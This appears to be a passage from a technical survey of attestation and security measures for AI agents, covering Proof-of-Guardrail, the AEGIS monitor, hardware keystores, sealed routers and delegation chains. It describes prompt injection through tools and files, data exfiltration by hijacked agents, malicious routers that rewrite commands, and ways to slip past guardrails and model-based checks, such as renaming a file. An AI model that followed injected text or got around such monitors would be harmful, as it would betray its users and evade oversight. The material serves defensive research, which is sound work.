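No code has changed, so a new quote would contain the same measurements. The enclave protects the misled agent from the operator just as it would protect a sound one. This may make the theft harder to notice, because the operator's monitoring tools can't inspect the enclave.

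Ordinary software keeps its instructions separate from its data. Forough and colleagues point out that an agent's model decides what to do from everything in its context, so an attacker can redirect it without breaking a login or a signature. Attesting the tools does not help much, because a genuine tool can pass on a hostile document. They cite an analysis of 847 attack scenarios in which connecting tools through MCP raised the success rate of prompt injection by 23% to 41%. One weakness described in the analysis is that text from all the connected servers reaches the model without a record of where each part came from.

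Attestation can still help if the measured software includes something that checks the agent.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that examines an agent's messages and tool calls and blocks those it judges unsafe. A developer who offers an agent online can claim to run one, but users have no way to check. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe how the developer can prove the claim without revealing the agent's own prompts. They built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro.

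1. The developer starts an enclave with a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings. Nitro measures this program.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent as a secret input. The measurement does not cover the agent.
3. A user sends a request x. The agent can reach a language model only through a proxy inside the enclave, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs.
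4. The wrapper takes the response r, calculates Hash(x, r) and requests an attestation document that contains the result.
5. The user checks Amazon's signature, compares the measurement with one calculated from the public source, and recalculates the hash from the request and the response.

If everything matches, the user knows that this response to this request came from the published wrapper and that nobody has altered it since, but learns nothing about which agent ran.

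Proof-of-Guardrail also has a version for the chat service Telegram, in which the agent requests the attestation by calling a tool. This version leaves the user's input, x, out of the hash. The proof therefore shows that the guardrail ran before the response but not what the user asked, so a dishonest developer could present a reassuring "yes" as the answer to a different question.

Verification failed all 10 times that the researchers changed the guardrail's code and all 200 times that they altered the attestation document or the response. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work, but the researchers did not try to fool the guardrail in these tests. The table gives average times.

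| Step | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Writing the response, safety test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Writing the response, fact test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Producing an attestation document took another tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. Individual times varied a lot, so the percentages are rough. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small one that could run OpenClaw without an enclave, mainly because the enclave keeps its whole system in memory.

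Jin and colleagues are careful to say that a proof of guardrail is not a proof of safety, and they give several reasons.

- The guardrail makes mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe.
- A malicious developer can study the public guardrail and find wording that gets past it. A financial news agent could then present a valid proof with misleading advice.
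- The agent may be able to get around the wrapper, for example by running commands inside the enclave. The researchers suggest loading only prompts and no executable code, but a coding agent could do little under that rule.

Another limit is that Llama Guard ran outside the enclave in the tests, and the wrapper reached it through OpenRouter, a commercial router. The attestation therefore shows that the wrapper asked for a verdict, but not that the verdict came from Llama Guard. The paper leaves users to decide whether to trust such outside services. Fixed rules like those Omega applies to tool calls avoid this problem because they don't need a second model's judgement.

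### AEGIS: checking what the agent does

A monitor can watch which files an agent opens and where it sends data, instead of judging its text. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that does this on computing clusters shared by many research projects. An agent on these clusters runs with its user's full permissions, so a hijacked agent can often read the user's other projects without breaking any access rule.

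In AEGIS, each agent starts with a signed profile of what its job requires. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and limits how much data it may send. A user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number in the cluster's scheduler, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

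A collector on each machine records when the agent opens files, transfers data, makes connections or starts programs. It uses eBPF, a way to run small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. Every second, the collector sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares the report with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to shared files, pause it, or end it and revoke its credentials. The verifier also raises an alert if one agent reads a file that another has just written, unless their profiles allow it.

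The researchers tried four attacks, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them.

| Source of the attack | What gave it away | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a shared research file | A forbidden file and network address | 68 bytes |
| Instructions another user's job left in a temporary folder | A forbidden network address | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool | A sensitive file and outgoing data | 519 bytes |
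| Two agents, one collecting data and one sending it | A forbidden file and the comparison between agents | 503 bytes |

Detection took about half a second, because the researchers started each attack midway through a one-second reporting period. The verifier used less than 0.06% of the processor's time. In a worst-case test, recording made opening files 24% slower and reading them 28% slower. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions.

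Four attacks are a small sample, and the same team designed both the attacks and the checks. In a simulation, switching off any one of four specialised checks made AEGIS miss exactly one attack. One of those checks, a list of known injection phrases, is off by default. The results therefore show that AEGIS can enforce a good profile, but not how often it would catch an unanticipated attack. An agent could leak data slowly to its permitted model provider without breaking any rule, as long as it stayed within its data limit.

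Half a second is also too long if the agent holds a valuable secret. A typical elliptic-curve private key is 32 bytes long, and the agent sent more than that in each of the four attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS limits the damage but does not prevent the first step.

AEGIS uses the word "attestation" for reports signed by ordinary monitoring software. It has no enclave and relies on the kernel, collector and scheduler being trustworthy, so a malicious operator could sign false reports. In an agent workspace, the collector could run in the measured part of a confidential VM, where the agent can't access it. A client could then use the VM's attestation quote to confirm that the collector was genuine, but would also need to attest the verifier.

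### Signing keys the agent can use but not read

Slow detection of misbehaviour matters less if the agent never holds the secret. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) consider agents that sign documents and software changes. The private key stays in a hardware keystore, such as a TPM or a smart card, which produces signatures without revealing the key.

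This stops theft of the key but not its misuse. A misled agent can still use the keystore to sign the wrong document, and the hardware can't detect that the request came from hostile text. Security researchers call this a confused-deputy problem. NVIDIA's credential proxy has the same problem, since an agent that never sees an API key can still send harmful requests that use it.

The design puts several checks in front of the key:

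1. The owner registers the agent and the keystore with each other.
2. The agent opens a session using the one-time keys from SAGA. The session records the user's exact request before the agent reads any outside text.
3. Fixed rules limit the tools and the number of signatures. If the user has already approved a particular document, the rules also compare its SHA-256 hash with that of the document the agent wants signed.
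4. A language model judges whether the requested signature fits the user's request. It sees details such as the file's name and size but not its contents.
5. If every check passes, the keystore signs.

The hash comparison works when the user has reviewed a finished software patch and only wants the agent to submit it. If the agent still has to write the patch, there is nothing to hash in advance, so a person must approve the signature.

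Sambrook and Sovio tested this with attack text from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and their own signing tasks. The user had approved a hash in advance. The table combines results from three models.

| Attacker's goal | Successes without the checks | Successes with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Sign the attacker's document before the real task | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
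| Reveal the private key | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Overall, the success rate fell from 18.1% to zero. In the first two rows, the key was in the keystore even without the checks, so the keystore alone failed to stop 18 of 108 attempts. In the third row, the unprotected agent had the key in an ordinary file, and moving it to a keystore left no file to read. The keystore in these tests was a software emulator, although the system also passed functional tests with a physical TPM. The checks blocked none of the legitimate tasks the agents attempted.

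The language model in step 4 was easy to fool. In a separate test, it was the only check, the user had asked for `contract.txt`, and the attacker wanted a different file signed. The model blocked every attack when that file was called `appendix_b.txt`, but none when it was renamed `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. With the new name, 44 of 60 attacks succeeded, compared with 45 of 60 without the model.

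Sambrook and Sovio therefore rely for security on the hash, or on a person if there is no hash, rather than on the model. In their tests of the second case, no attack succeeded, but the approval requests all expired unanswered. The result assumes that a person would never approve a bad request, but someone who receives fifty approval requests a day may stop reading them.

The most useful idea here is for the user to fix the exact result before the agent reads anything hostile. For payments, Sambrook and Sovio likewise suggest that the user approve the amount and recipient before the agent opens the invoice.

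The design assumes that nobody has tampered with the operating system kernel. On a rented server, the operator could bypass the checks and send requests straight to the keystore. The owner could run the checks in an enclave and configure the keystore to accept requests only from there. The design would also need post-quantum cryptography, because its sessions use X25519 and its signatures use RSA or a 256-bit elliptic curve.

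### Routers between the agent and its model

Many agents reach online models through a router, a service that gives access to several providers with one address and account. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens another to the provider, so the router can read and change everything the agent and provider send each other.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious router can copy passwords and API keys from prompts. The router can also rewrite a command in the model's reply, or replace the name of a software package with a similar name that the attacker has registered. A coding agent would then run the command or install the package. To avoid detection, the router can wait for a certain keyword or number of requests before doing this.

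*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found malicious routers in real use, but they may not be common. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers and confirmed no malicious insertions in the 3,332 responses they screened. Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. The researchers could not tell whether those routers had added hidden text or counted tokens differently.

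The requests in that study were harmless and contained no credentials worth stealing, so a router that attacked only certain users or quietly copied keys would have passed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. Their result is reassuring about careless tampering but not about targeted theft.

Xie and colleagues propose sealing the router in an enclave. Their system, also called AEGIS but unrelated to the cluster monitor, puts only the code that handles the text of requests and replies into a Nitro enclave and leaves accounts and billing outside. This code has 851 lines, few enough for a client to review. When the researchers planted ten flaws in it, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

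A small client-side program sends a nonce and receives an attestation document that covers the nonce and the enclave's TLS certificate. The program releases the prompt only if the measurement matches code that the client has audited and rebuilt. The enclave then forwards the prompt unchanged. The operator can choose among approved providers by name, but their addresses are part of the measured code, so the operator can't redirect the prompt.

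All four types of attack in the researchers' tests succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against the sealed one. For a small request, the sealed router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, 2 of which came from the enclave. For a 4 MB request, it added 183 milliseconds.

The operator still sees the size and timing of each message. Models usually send their replies a few characters at a time, and Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can partly reconstruct the text from the lengths of the pieces. The operator also owns the accounts with the providers. If a provider lets account holders view past requests, the operator could read the prompts without accessing the enclave. A client should therefore check how those accounts store data.

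A router sealed in an enclave cannot stop a genuine model from following instructions on a hostile web page. The prototype also covers only one router. If that router forwards requests to another, the second needs its own enclave, and the first must verify the second's attestation before sending it anything.

### Chains of agents

The same problem arises when agents delegate work. Suppose a client attests a travel agent, which asks a booking agent for a room, and the booking agent calls a payment agent. The client's quote covers only the travel agent.

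The travel agent could attest the booking agent before sharing any data. If the travel agent's measured code contains a fixed list of acceptable builds, the client can rely on that check, much as it relies on a measured VM to check its GPU. But each company in the chain may use different hardware and update its software without telling the others. According to Forough and colleagues, current enclave designs have no built-in way to combine attestation evidence along a chain, and nobody has proposed a complete method that also covers freshness, revocation and the limits of each delegation.

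Separate proofs at each step are possible but add delay. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) notes that they also leave a record of every boundary the data crossed. Based on the Proof-of-Guardrail times, producing and checking attestations for five agents working one after another would add about half a second. The bigger obstacle may be that neither the MCP nor the A2A protocol has a standard place to put a proof.

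Even if we knew which code ran at each step, the task could have changed along the way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a coordinating agent may summarise the user's request, pass on only part of it, and leave the next agent to call a tool with credentials that don't identify the user. It recommends narrowing permissions at each step, so that an agent asked to summarise a document does not inherit the right to edit it. The payment agent in the example should receive permission to make one payment to one hotel, up to a fixed amount.

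*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) addresses what happens after something goes wrong. The software that hosts each agent signs a hash of everything the agent sends. When one company's agent delegates to another's, both companies sign a record of the delegation. Suppose a travel company's agent delegates to a booking company's agent, and a thief steals the booking company's key. To forge a record of the travel company requesting a fraudulent payment, the thief would also need the travel company's key.

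In a test with a parent agent, a child agent, a tool and a local model, all 30 signed tasks passed verification. Tasks took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without signatures. Liu and Yu assume that the hosting software is trustworthy, and they use Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature. An enclave could support that assumption if its attestation quote covered the signing key, and a post-quantum signature could replace Ed25519.

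These records don't prevent prompt injection. If a hotel's web page misleads the booking agent, the agent's false answer will have a valid signature and reach the travel agent as a trusted result. An investigator could later use the signatures to find which agent first sent the false answer.
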